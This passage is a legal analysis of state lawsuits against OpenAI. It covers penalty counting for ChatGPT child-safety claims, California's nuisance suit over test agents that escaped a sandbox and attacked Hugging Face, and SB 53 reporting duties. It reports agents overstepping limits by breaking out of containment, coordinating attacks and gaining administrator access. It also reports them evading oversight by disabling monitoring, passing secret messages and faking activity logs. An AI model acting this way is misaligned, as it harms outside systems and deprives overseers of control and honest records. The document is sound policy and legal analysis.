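The unfairness claims raise a different issue. OpenAI can tell the judge that ChatGPT helps millions of people with schoolwork, jobs and health questions, and that this outweighs the harm to a much smaller number. Even JB McCuskey, the West Virginia attorney general, said when he announced his suit that AI would cure cancer, according to Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. The states can avoid arguing about the value of chatbots in general by attacking specific choices. A chatbot with proper age checks would still help people with their jobs, so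 the relevant comparison is between the harm that age checks would prevent and what they would cost. (OpenAI may also invoke free speech and the federal law that protects websites from liability for users' posts.)

### Counting violations

Florida's maximum penalty is $10,000 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The statute doesn't specify whether to count each false statement, each user or each day. The table applies the maximum to several counting methods, using numbers from Florida's allegations where available. The complaint alleges that "millions" of Floridians use ChatGPT and that "tens of thousands" of them are under 13, so the table uses the lowest figures those words allow.

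| Method | Number of violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| By statement: each kind of deceptive statement or omission in Florida's deception count | 5 | $50,000 |
| By day: from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to the lawsuit | 1,279 | $12.79 million |
| By user under 13 | 20,000 | $200 million |
| By user of any age | 2 million | $20 billion |

The figures range from $50,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI, to $20 billion. Florida says investors valued the company at $850 billion in June, so the highest figure would be more than 2% of that valuation.

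Courts often count violations by the number of people a company tried to deceive. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court held that the number of violations depended on how many people heard the misrepresentations, not on how many lies each person heard. This prevents a company from paying the same amount for deceiving one family as for deceiving a million. Counting by day suits a continuing failure, such as disobeying an order, but doesn't reflect how many people the company reached.

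Counting violations by user requires evidence that users saw the statement. Most of Florida's ChatGPT users have presumably never seen the LinkedIn posts in which OpenAI made its claim about teenagers. A lack of similar evidence reduced the penalty in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California case about pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had imposed nearly $344 million by counting marketing communications at $1,250 each. The appeals court removed about $42 million because the state had not proved what salespeople said in individual conversations. Florida would have an easier time with a false statement on ChatGPT's sign-up page, or with an omission that affected every user.

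Some legislatures have specified how to count violations. Iowa's statute allows up to $40,000 per violation but forbids counting the same course of conduct more than once merely because the company repeated it to more than one person. Five deceptive practices would therefore cost OpenAI at most $200,000 under this provision, however many Iowans used ChatGPT. Iowa can seek an additional penalty for violations against older people, and Zweifel-Keegan reports that the state's petition highlights OpenAI's events for seniors for this reason.

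A judge can impose less than the maximum penalty. In *United States v. Reader's Digest* (1981), a federal appeals court treated each of about 17.9 million misleading mailings as a separate violation. At up to $10,000 per violation, the penalty could have reached $179 billion, but the court upheld one of $1.75 million, or about ten cents per mailing. It considered the company's good or bad faith, the injury to the public, the company's ability to pay, the profit from the violations and the need to uphold the FTC's authority. The US Constitution also forbids fines grossly disproportionate to the offense.

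Florida is therefore very unlikely to collect $20 billion from OpenAI. The figure matters more in settlement talks, because the company can't be certain how a judge in Highlands County will count violations. OpenAI also knows that Meta recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, before the October suits (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

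### Why the states sued separately

The eight October plaintiffs filed separately, whereas most of the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023 joined a single federal lawsuit. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said separate suits let each state use its own consumer law. Mike Hilgers of Nebraska said he wanted Nebraska parents on the jury, as Opsahl reported. Kris Kobach of Kansas was more concerned with timing and said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 AI bills had not received a committee vote.

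Filing under state law also helps keep the cases out of federal court. A company can often move a lawsuit there if the plaintiff makes a federal claim or is a citizen of a different state, but the second ground doesn't apply to a state government, which isn't a citizen of any state. Florida disclaims any federal claim and says it cites the federal children's privacy law only to support its claims under Florida law. A local judge may also already know the issues. In May 2026, the court in Polk County, where Iowa sued OpenAI, let the state's consumer-fraud suit against the gaming company Roblox proceed, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Newsroom*.

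OpenAI now has to defend ten cases under ten sets of rules, and one unfavorable verdict could determine how much it pays to settle the rest. It could also receive contradictory orders about how ChatGPT must treat minors. Separate cases burden the states too, since a win in Nebraska doesn't bind a court in Kansas, and each state must prove its own case.

### Shared outside lawyers

The eight October suits are not fully independent of one another. Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share outside counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical. The Iowa Attorney General's Office asked, in *Retention of Special Counsel*, for authority to hire the law firm Kibler Fowler & Cave for its OpenAI investigation on a contingent fee, which would give the firm a share of any money it won.

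Florida and Texas also share a lawyer, Ashley Keller of Keller Postman. Texas hired the trial lawyer Tony Buzbee as well. The Texas petition repeats Florida's accusation that OpenAI grew through "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users", replacing "Floridians" with "Texans".

Attorneys general have practical reasons to hire private firms. Few state offices have enough lawyers and technical experts to take on a company as rich as OpenAI, and under a contingency fee, taxpayers owe the firm no fee if the case fails. Some states say they could not easily bring certain cases without outside firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Turn to Outside Firms to Generate Big Privacy Settlements*. Copying another state's complaint is also acceptable if the facts and the law are similar.

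Critics argue that a lawyer on commission will seek money rather than justice, which should be a public lawyer's aim. The Institute for Legal Reform (2020), an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, warns that outside firms may inflate their demands to increase their own share. The institute represents businesses that attorneys general sue, but local prosecutors in California have made a similar objection. According to Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm that defends companies, the prosecutors warned that these contracts would damage public confidence that civil law enforcement is neutral.

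The prosecutors were responding to *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), in which the California Supreme Court allowed local governments to hire private lawyers on contingency for a lead paint case. The court required government lawyers to keep control of the case, including any decision to settle. Gibson Dunn puts the private lawyers' share at 17% of a $1.15 billion judgment, though the parties later settled for $305 million.

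In the OpenAI cases, a law firm paid a percentage of the money recovered might prefer a large payment with weaker conditions. It would earn nothing from changes to the product, even though a change such as better age checks might help children most. There is no sign of this yet, as the states have asked for extensive changes to ChatGPT as well as money. The risk will be greatest when they negotiate a settlement.

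Outside firms can also have conflicts of interest. Alaska and Utah each dismissed Motley Rice from opioid litigation, accusing it of using its work for the state to find evidence for other clients, according to Legal Newsline. The same concern would arise if a firm had access to documents a state had subpoenaed from OpenAI and also represented families suing the company. An attorney general can forbid this in the contract with the firm.

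Open Casebook identifies another controversy, suspected "pay-to-play", in which a firm donates to an attorney general's campaign and then receives a contract. The American Tort Reform Association's *Attorney General Transparency* reports that some legislatures have responded by capping contingent fees or requiring open bidding. None of these objections is a defense to the claim that OpenAI misled parents. At most, a judge who found that a private firm was running a state's case could disqualify the firm, and the state would have to continue with other lawyers.

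## Public nuisance and negligence claims over unsafe testing

Laws against deceiving customers do not easily cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI. A state that wants to sue over the test itself has to rely on public nuisance and negligence, older law on harm to outsiders that courts developed for problems such as factory smoke and burst dams.

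California sued OpenAI in November 2026 for creating a public nuisance. Florida has pleaded nuisance, negligence and defective design over ChatGPT, and Arkansas added common-law claims to its ChatGPT suit.

| Claim | What the state must prove | Must someone already have suffered harm? | Can it cover a model the company never released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | No | Yes |
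| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right | Not always, since a court can stop a serious threat | Yes |
| Negligence | Carelessness that breached a duty and caused damage | Yes | Yes, if the test injured someone |
| Strict product liability | A defective product that caused injury | Yes | Generally no, because the company must have supplied the product |

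### California's complaint

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack, according to Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It appears to be the first state lawsuit over the incident, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent; OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company; and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that let the state add other defendants later.

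In the caption, Bonta cites the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), California's main consumer-protection statute, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which allows an authorized public officer to abate, or end, a public nuisance.

Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be deceptive and destructive but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Since OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test, the case depends on whether the sandbox and the monitoring were good enough to replace them. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring required by its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. He also alleges that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that roughly 700 of them then attacked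 Hugging Face.

California Attorney General Bonta presents the attack as part of a pattern. He alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked informational websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI has reportedly admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing. That admission is the most important evidence of a pattern, but it does not show how many of the incidents affected anyone outside the company.

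According to Boone, OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI has since published reports and strengthened its safeguards. There is evidence that other labs have the same problem. In their own lawsuit against five developers, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups cite a news report that an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

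But pointing to an industry-wide problem is a weak legal defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry did not supply such radios. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI's argument also helps the state, because if every major lab had identified the danger, OpenAI would struggle to call the July attack unforeseeable.

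The later improvements are more useful to OpenAI, because a judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made. Bonta anticipated this argument and, according to Boone, cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### The Unfair Competition Law claim

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". It does not require a sale, so a company's testing program can violate it. This gives California an advantage over Iowa, whose consumer fraud law requires a link to sales or advertising.

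"Fraudulent" here means likely to deceive the public. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised secure sandboxes and robust monitoring and provided neither. He must show that specific statements were false when OpenAI made them, but he does not have to prove that the escape hurt anyone.

A practice is "unlawful" under the UCL if it violates another law, which could be the nuisance statute or California's law on frontier AI. The state's computer-crime law is a less promising choice because it punishes people who *knowingly* access a system without permission, and OpenAI says it did not intend the attack. California courts disagree about what makes a practice "unfair". Some weigh its harm against its usefulness, while others require a link to a policy in existing legislation.

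The attorney general can sue under the UCL without having lost money or property, but a private plaintiff cannot. This may be a serious obstacle for the advocacy groups that have sued AI developers. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that one nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Private plaintiffs face a similar obstacle in public nuisance cases, where they must have suffered a special injury that the rest of the public did not.

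### Penalties and profits

Bonta is seeking an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, civil penalties and the surrender of profits from the risky practices. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) describes the suit as seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's caption lists penalties and equitable relief instead. Not seeking damages makes the case easier to prove, since the state would need evidence of its losses to win damages.

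According to Headwaters Wire, the state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two OpenAI entities would owe at most $400,000 together. Counting each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack would raise the maximum to $88 million. If the judge instead counted each deceived consumer, and the state proved that OpenAI's statements about its testing reached a million Californians, the maximum would be $5 billion.

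A 2023 statute lets California's attorney general seek to make a company surrender its profits under the UCL, whereas private plaintiffs can generally recover only what the company took from them. Those profits would be difficult to calculate here because OpenAI never sold the prototype. The state would probably have to show that careless testing let the company release other models sooner or more cheaply, and then work out how much it earned as a result.

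### The elements of public nuisance

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, as anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property so as to interfere with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), a case about a street gang in San Jose, the California Supreme Court required the interference to be both substantial and unreasonable. The state must also prove that the defendant caused the interference, and some states require proof that the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm.

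The **public right** element is the hardest for California. Hugging Face is a private company, and breaking into its servers is primarily a wrong against Hugging Face, which can sue for itself. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of a polluted stream. The pollution is a public nuisance if it closes a public beach or kills the fish that everybody had a right to catch, but not merely because it deprives a hundred landowners of water for their own land.

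Bonta therefore says the danger extends to every computer connected to the internet. According to Barmann, Bonta cites fears for power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and financial institutions. An attack that shut down a regional hospital network would interfere with a public right much more clearly than the theft of some credentials and internal datasets did. The state can argue that Hugging Face resembles public infrastructure because so many developers rely on it, but Hugging Face reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

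The state can sue before an agent causes serious harm, such as cutting power to a hospital. Courts have long treated explosives stored in the middle of a city as a public nuisance, even if nothing has exploded. However, a judge will usually want proof that serious harm is probable, and a list of things an agent might attack does not provide it. The records of the 80 incidents might provide it, and the comparison with explosives would be a good one if agents repeatedly reached outside systems and only luck kept them away from anything vital.

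**Substantial and unreasonable interference.** The interference must be more than an annoyance, so an agent reading a public web page it was not supposed to visit would not qualify. To decide whether a serious interference is unreasonable, the judge weighs the harm against the social value of the conduct. OpenAI can argue that its hacking tests have great social value, since a lab that never measures how well a model can hack may unknowingly release a dangerous one. The state's best answer is to challenge how OpenAI carried out the tests rather than the value of testing. The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after shutting down an internal service that agents had taken over. A judge could find that a longer delay would have done society very little harm.

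Causation is simpler in an AI escape than in most modern nuisance cases, where companies can blame someone else whose choices led to the harm, as gunmakers blame criminals and drug companies blame doctors. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face directly, and the company can't shift the blame to them because an AI agent is not a legal person. OpenAI could point to the unknown software flaw that let the agents out, or to weaknesses in Hugging Face's own security. But its test was designed to measure how well models exploit such flaws, so it could hardly say that it didn't expect them to try to exploit one.

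**Control.** A court deciding a nuisance case would ask whether OpenAI had power over the activity and could have stopped it, even if it lost control of its agents in the everyday sense. OpenAI built the sandbox, started the tests and could shut down the computers the agents ran on. According to Headwaters Wire, Bonta notes that OpenAI announced on 25 September that it was pausing training of its most capable models and ended the pause on 1 October, which suggests that it can stop dangerous work when it wants to. The result might be different if a model copied itself onto strangers' servers and kept running there. Rhode Island's supreme court threw out a lead paint case in 2008 partly because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children. California's courts ask instead whether the defendant created or helped to create the nuisance, so OpenAI could be liable there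 even for an agent it could no longer switch off.

### Lead paint in California and opioids in Oklahoma

State courts disagree sharply about how far public nuisance extends beyond its traditional uses, and this could determine whether other states can bring suits like California's.

*People v. ConAgra* (2017) is the leading example of the broad view. Ten California cities and counties sued companies that had decades earlier promoted lead paint for use inside homes. The paint was on the walls of private houses that the companies had never owned. The appeals court nevertheless found a public right, reasoning that housing is an essential community resource, like water or electricity. It held the companies liable because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. The court limited the remedy to houses built before 1951 because the state had not proved that the promotion affected later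 ones.

Bonta could argue that internet-connected computers are now as essential to a community as water. He could also use *ConAgra* as a model for abatement, because the judge in that case ordered the companies to pay into a fund for inspecting homes and removing hazards. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. A court could order OpenAI to pay for finding and repairing systems its agents had entered. An order to pay for better security at every business in California would go much further, and the state would struggle to connect most of that cost to OpenAI.

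The knowledge requirement in *ConAgra* may be OpenAI's best protection under the broad view. The paint companies knew that lead poisons people. The state would have to show that OpenAI knew its own sandbox was likely to fail, not just that sandboxes can fail. The 27 June alert and the takeover of an internal service are strong evidence that it knew, but OpenAI can reply that it believed it had fixed the problem.

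The Oklahoma Supreme Court took the narrow view of public nuisance in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021). A trial judge had found that the company marketed opioids misleadingly and ordered it to pay $465 million toward ending the state's opioid crisis. The supreme court reversed the judgment because selling a lawful product rarely violates a public right, and because Johnson & Johnson could not control how people used its pills after it sold them. The court also worried that manufacturers would remain liable forever for products they had sold.

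These objections are weak when applied to a failed AI test. OpenAI had not sold the escaped agents to anyone, was running them itself, and could end the danger by ending the test. In this respect, the Hugging Face attack resembles traditional nuisances, such as a factory leaking chemicals, more than lead paint or opioids do.

However, the Oklahoma court also said that public nuisance is for discrete, localized problems and that judges should leave policy problems to legislators. OpenAI could use this argument almost anywhere. It has already argued in a private lawsuit that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. A judge might well agree if asked to write safety rules for a whole industry, but deciding whether one company should have fixed its sandbox before restarting a test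 is ordinary work for a court.

The ruling could limit what Oklahoma's attorney general, an OpenAI critic who signed the August 2026 letter, can do next. It does not bind judges in San Francisco, who must follow *ConAgra* unless another California appeals court disagrees with it or the state's supreme court overrules it.

### Florida's nuisance and product claims

Florida's six common-law counts concern the publicly available ChatGPT, not internal tests. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls it unusual for a state to treat a chatbot as both a defective product and a public nuisance.

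The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges in its nuisance count that ChatGPT damages public health by encouraging self-harm, violence and addiction. This claim is weaker than California's on two elements. Most of the alleged injuries happened to individuals in private conversations, and many private injuries do not necessarily violate a public right. Users' own decisions also come between the chatbot and much of the harm.

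Florida precedent also makes these claims harder to win. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of Miami-Dade County's nuisance and negligence suit against gunmakers. The court described the county's request for safer guns as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. OpenAI can make the same objection if a state asks a judge to order changes to ChatGPT's design.

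Florida can win on its defective-design count without proving carelessness if it shows that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and that the defect caused injury. The state argues persuasively that nobody expects a chatbot to suggest self-harm. It also proposes safer alternatives, such as a chatbot without the features that caused harm, but describes them only vaguely in the complaint. In another count, Florida alleges that OpenAI failed to warn users of ChatGPT's dangers.

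OpenAI can reply that product liability covers things like cars and ladders, not conversations. A federal judge in Florida partly rejected that argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Under this approach, missing age checks could be a defect. A harmful answer is harder to classify because it is both something the software did and speech.

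Product liability would be of little use against an internal test, because it applies to companies that put a product on the market. OpenAI never marketed its prototype, even though the prototype escaped onto the internet.

### Duty and damage to the state

In a negligence case, the state must first show that the company owed a duty of care. Florida claims that OpenAI voluntarily accepted this duty in return for the privilege of distributing ChatGPT in the state. *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) gives it a better argument. The Florida Supreme Court held in that case that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk generally has a duty to reduce it or take precautions. A lab that prompts AI agents to hack creates such a risk to the owners of other computers.

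Both states use OpenAI's warnings as evidence that it could foresee harm. Bonta notes that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and Florida cites warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Using the warnings this way is fair, but it may lead companies to say less about the dangers they find. A judge could reduce this problem by giving more weight to what engineers knew about a particular test than to executives' general warnings.

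Even a clear duty to a user or a hacked company does not establish a duty to the state. Florida alleges that OpenAI also owed the state a duty, and that ChatGPT imposed "severe economic costs" on it. The complaint's nuisance count gives no figure for those costs. They might include police work, medical care and mental health services, but many courts do not let a government recover the cost of ordinary public services from the party that made them necessary unless a statute allows it. Florida's legislature has passed no such statute for chatbots. It did pass one in 1994 to help the state recover Medicaid spending on smokers, and tobacco companies settled for $11.3 billion three years later.

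Arkansas faces the same difficulty. In *Ashley County v. Pfizer* (2009), Arkansas counties sued makers of cold medicine for the public cost of methamphetamine, which criminals were making from the pills. A federal appeals court applying Arkansas law rejected the negligence and nuisance claims because the criminals' actions came between the companies' sales and the counties' costs. OpenAI will almost certainly cite the decision, though it does not bind the state court hearing Arkansas's case against the company.

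Negligence law also limits what outsiders can recover when a test escapes containment. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), local businesses lost customers after a gas leak drove thousands of people from their homes. The California Supreme Court held that the gas company owed no duty to prevent purely financial losses of that kind. If an AI agent shut down a payment network for a day, shops that lost sales would face the same rule.

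A state would have a much stronger negligence claim if agents damaged its own computers. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies allege that AI agents tried to hack the digital library of the University of New Mexico, a state institution. The state could try to recover what it spent on investigating and repairing its systems, though a failed attempt may have cost it very little.

A state could also try strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which neither California nor Florida has pleaded. In *Cities Service v. State* (1975), a dam at a Florida phosphate mine broke and released about a billion gallons of slime, killing fish in the Peace River. The state sued, and an appeals court held the company liable without proof of carelessness because it had kept something dangerous on its land and let it escape. An AI agent that escapes from a sandbox is an obvious comparison,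 but courts usually reserve this rule for activities that remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Bonta's case against OpenAI rests on the opposite claim, that better safeguards and monitoring would have made the tests safe.

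## State laws written for frontier AI

In 2025 California passed the first US statute aimed at frontier developers, and New York soon followed. Texas passed a broader AI law that bans certain harmful uses. These laws let an attorney general sue for breach of a specific duty instead of arguing that a law on false advertising covers an AI lab. But the duties are narrow. For example, California's emergency officials concluded that the state's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

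| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Texas: TRAIGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Frontier developers, whose models take more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train; the framework duty and the penalties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas or does business there, with no compute or revenue threshold |
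| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents; make no false safety statements | The same, plus filing a disclosure statement every two years | Not to develop or deploy AI for certain harmful purposes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | None |
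| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day for a continuing one |
| Right to cure | No | No | Yes, within 60 days |
| Who may sue for penalties | Only the attorney general | Only the attorney general | Only the attorney general |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

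### What SB 53 requires

According to the California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 only requires developers to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those above the act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The act does not set a safety standard. It has four main parts besides its whistleblower rules, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

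A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what protections it then adds, and how it uses outside evaluators. The framework must also cover the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

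Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in it. This duty does not apply to a model that a company only tests internally, so OpenAI did not have to publish a report on the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

Developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

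Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue only large frontier developers, for up to $1 million per violation depending on how serious it is. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would be breaking the law, but the attorney general would have to use another statute, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, to punish it. SB 53's penalty section also doesn't mention injunctions, so an attorney general who wants a court to change how a company tests its models needs another law to do so.

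### Was the Hugging Face attack a critical safety incident?

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The July 2026 attack clearly falls outside three of them.

| Kind of incident | The July 2026 attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical settings that make it work), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury | No reported theft of weights, and no reported injury |
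| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | The agents took credentials and accessed datasets, which is far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is reported to have been hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

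There is evidence of the deception that the fourth definition requires. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, an obvious way to defeat monitoring.

The law excludes an evaluation only if it was "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behavior in question is deceiving the developer. OpenAI could reply that the attack happened during a test, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether the agents would falsify their records.

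The state would have more trouble proving a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could argue that agents able to escape a sandbox and coordinate an attack on one company could do the same to a hospital network. OpenAI could respond that the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test. Its representative John Lindsay told legislators on 10 August that three unusual conditions had combined to allow the attack, including reduced safeguards and an especially persistent internal model. He said these conditions did not represent normal use, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He declined to say how the law would classify the incident.

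At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The office's reading is reasonable, and a court would probably give it some weight. But Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August, and the faked logs make it less clear than it seemed at the time that the fourth definition does not apply.

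If the attack did qualify, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered it. OpenAI says it connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, which would have given it until 4 August to report. The state could argue that the deadline was 20 July, because OpenAI had learned by 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal services. OpenAI announced the attack publicly on 21 July and told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, as KQED notes. Neither step necessarily satisfies the duty to report to the emergency office, but a judge would be unlikely to impose a large penalty on a company that had already disclosed the attack publicly.

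### The gap in incident reporting

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about cyberattacks. A serious attack that caused less than $1 billion in damage might never be reported to the emergency office.

The legislature chose this narrow definition. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* sums up the rule on hacked code as "no harm, no need to report". A high threshold could keep a small office from being overwhelmed by reports of trivial glitches. But a near miss often reveals more about a danger than a trivial glitch does, and a company that has contained one has an obvious reason not to disclose it.

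The compute threshold leaves another gap, because SB 53 encourages but doesn't require developers to report critical incidents involving less powerful models. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the hearing that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, and she suggested that legislators consider whether the threshold is still right.

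State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the OpenAI attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to undergo yearly outside audits, be able to shut a model down, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Incidents included a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Wiener is probably right, though OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk under SB 1047 too. Newsom's office responded to the criticism that he had signed SB 53, which it said was "designed to be updated".

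In August, OpenAI also said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Breaking a published framework

A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework, even if nobody was hurt and no customer read the document. An attorney general can therefore sue without a critical safety incident, which makes the framework duty the most promising basis for an SB 53 case over the Hugging Face attack.

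California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI never carried out the continuous monitoring promised in its Preparedness Framework. To bring an SB 53 claim on this basis, he would have to show that the Preparedness Framework is part of the framework OpenAI must follow by law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet the legal requirement, and it could argue that only this newer document binds it. But the company told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit the regulations. Bonta could quote that statement to argue that the Preparedness Framework is part of what the law requires OpenAI to follow.

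The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times in 2026. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explain that the Frontier Governance Framework commits OpenAI to rating each new model from one to three in four areas:

- cyber offense;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
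- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

OpenAI published no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It did assess GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with SB 53, and it can argue that those assessments covered much of the same ground under different labels. That argument is weakest for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. If OpenAI promised a rating in the framework and never made one, the violation looks fairly clear. Penalties for three violations would total at most $3 million.

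No attorney general is publicly known to have sued or collected a penalty under SB 53. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

### California's November lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta does not appear to be seeking SB 53 penalties in his lawsuit against OpenAI. He does not mention SB 53 in the complaint's caption or introductory allegations, and he reportedly wants $2,500 per violation, which is the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL).

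The emergency office's position probably explains why Bonta would avoid a claim over the missing incident report, since he would have to persuade a judge that the state's own agency had misread the law. It doesn't explain why he would leave out a claim that OpenAI broke its framework. He comes close to making that claim when he alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

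The UCL has practical advantages, though. It allows an injunction and the surrender of profits, and it lacks SB 53's good-faith exception. Its penalty per violation is much smaller, but a judge may count many more violations. At $2,500 each, 400 violations equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, and a misleading public statement could easily reach 400 people.

Bonta can also use SB 53 in a suit under the UCL. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies in place, so he could argue that breaking the framework was an "unlawful" practice and ask for an injunction.

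Private plaintiffs might also try to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) over SB 53 violations, although only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company bring a UCL claim over cigarette sales to minors, even though the criminal law against those sales gave it no right to sue. Private plaintiffs would still have to show that they lost money or property.

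### New York's RAISE Act

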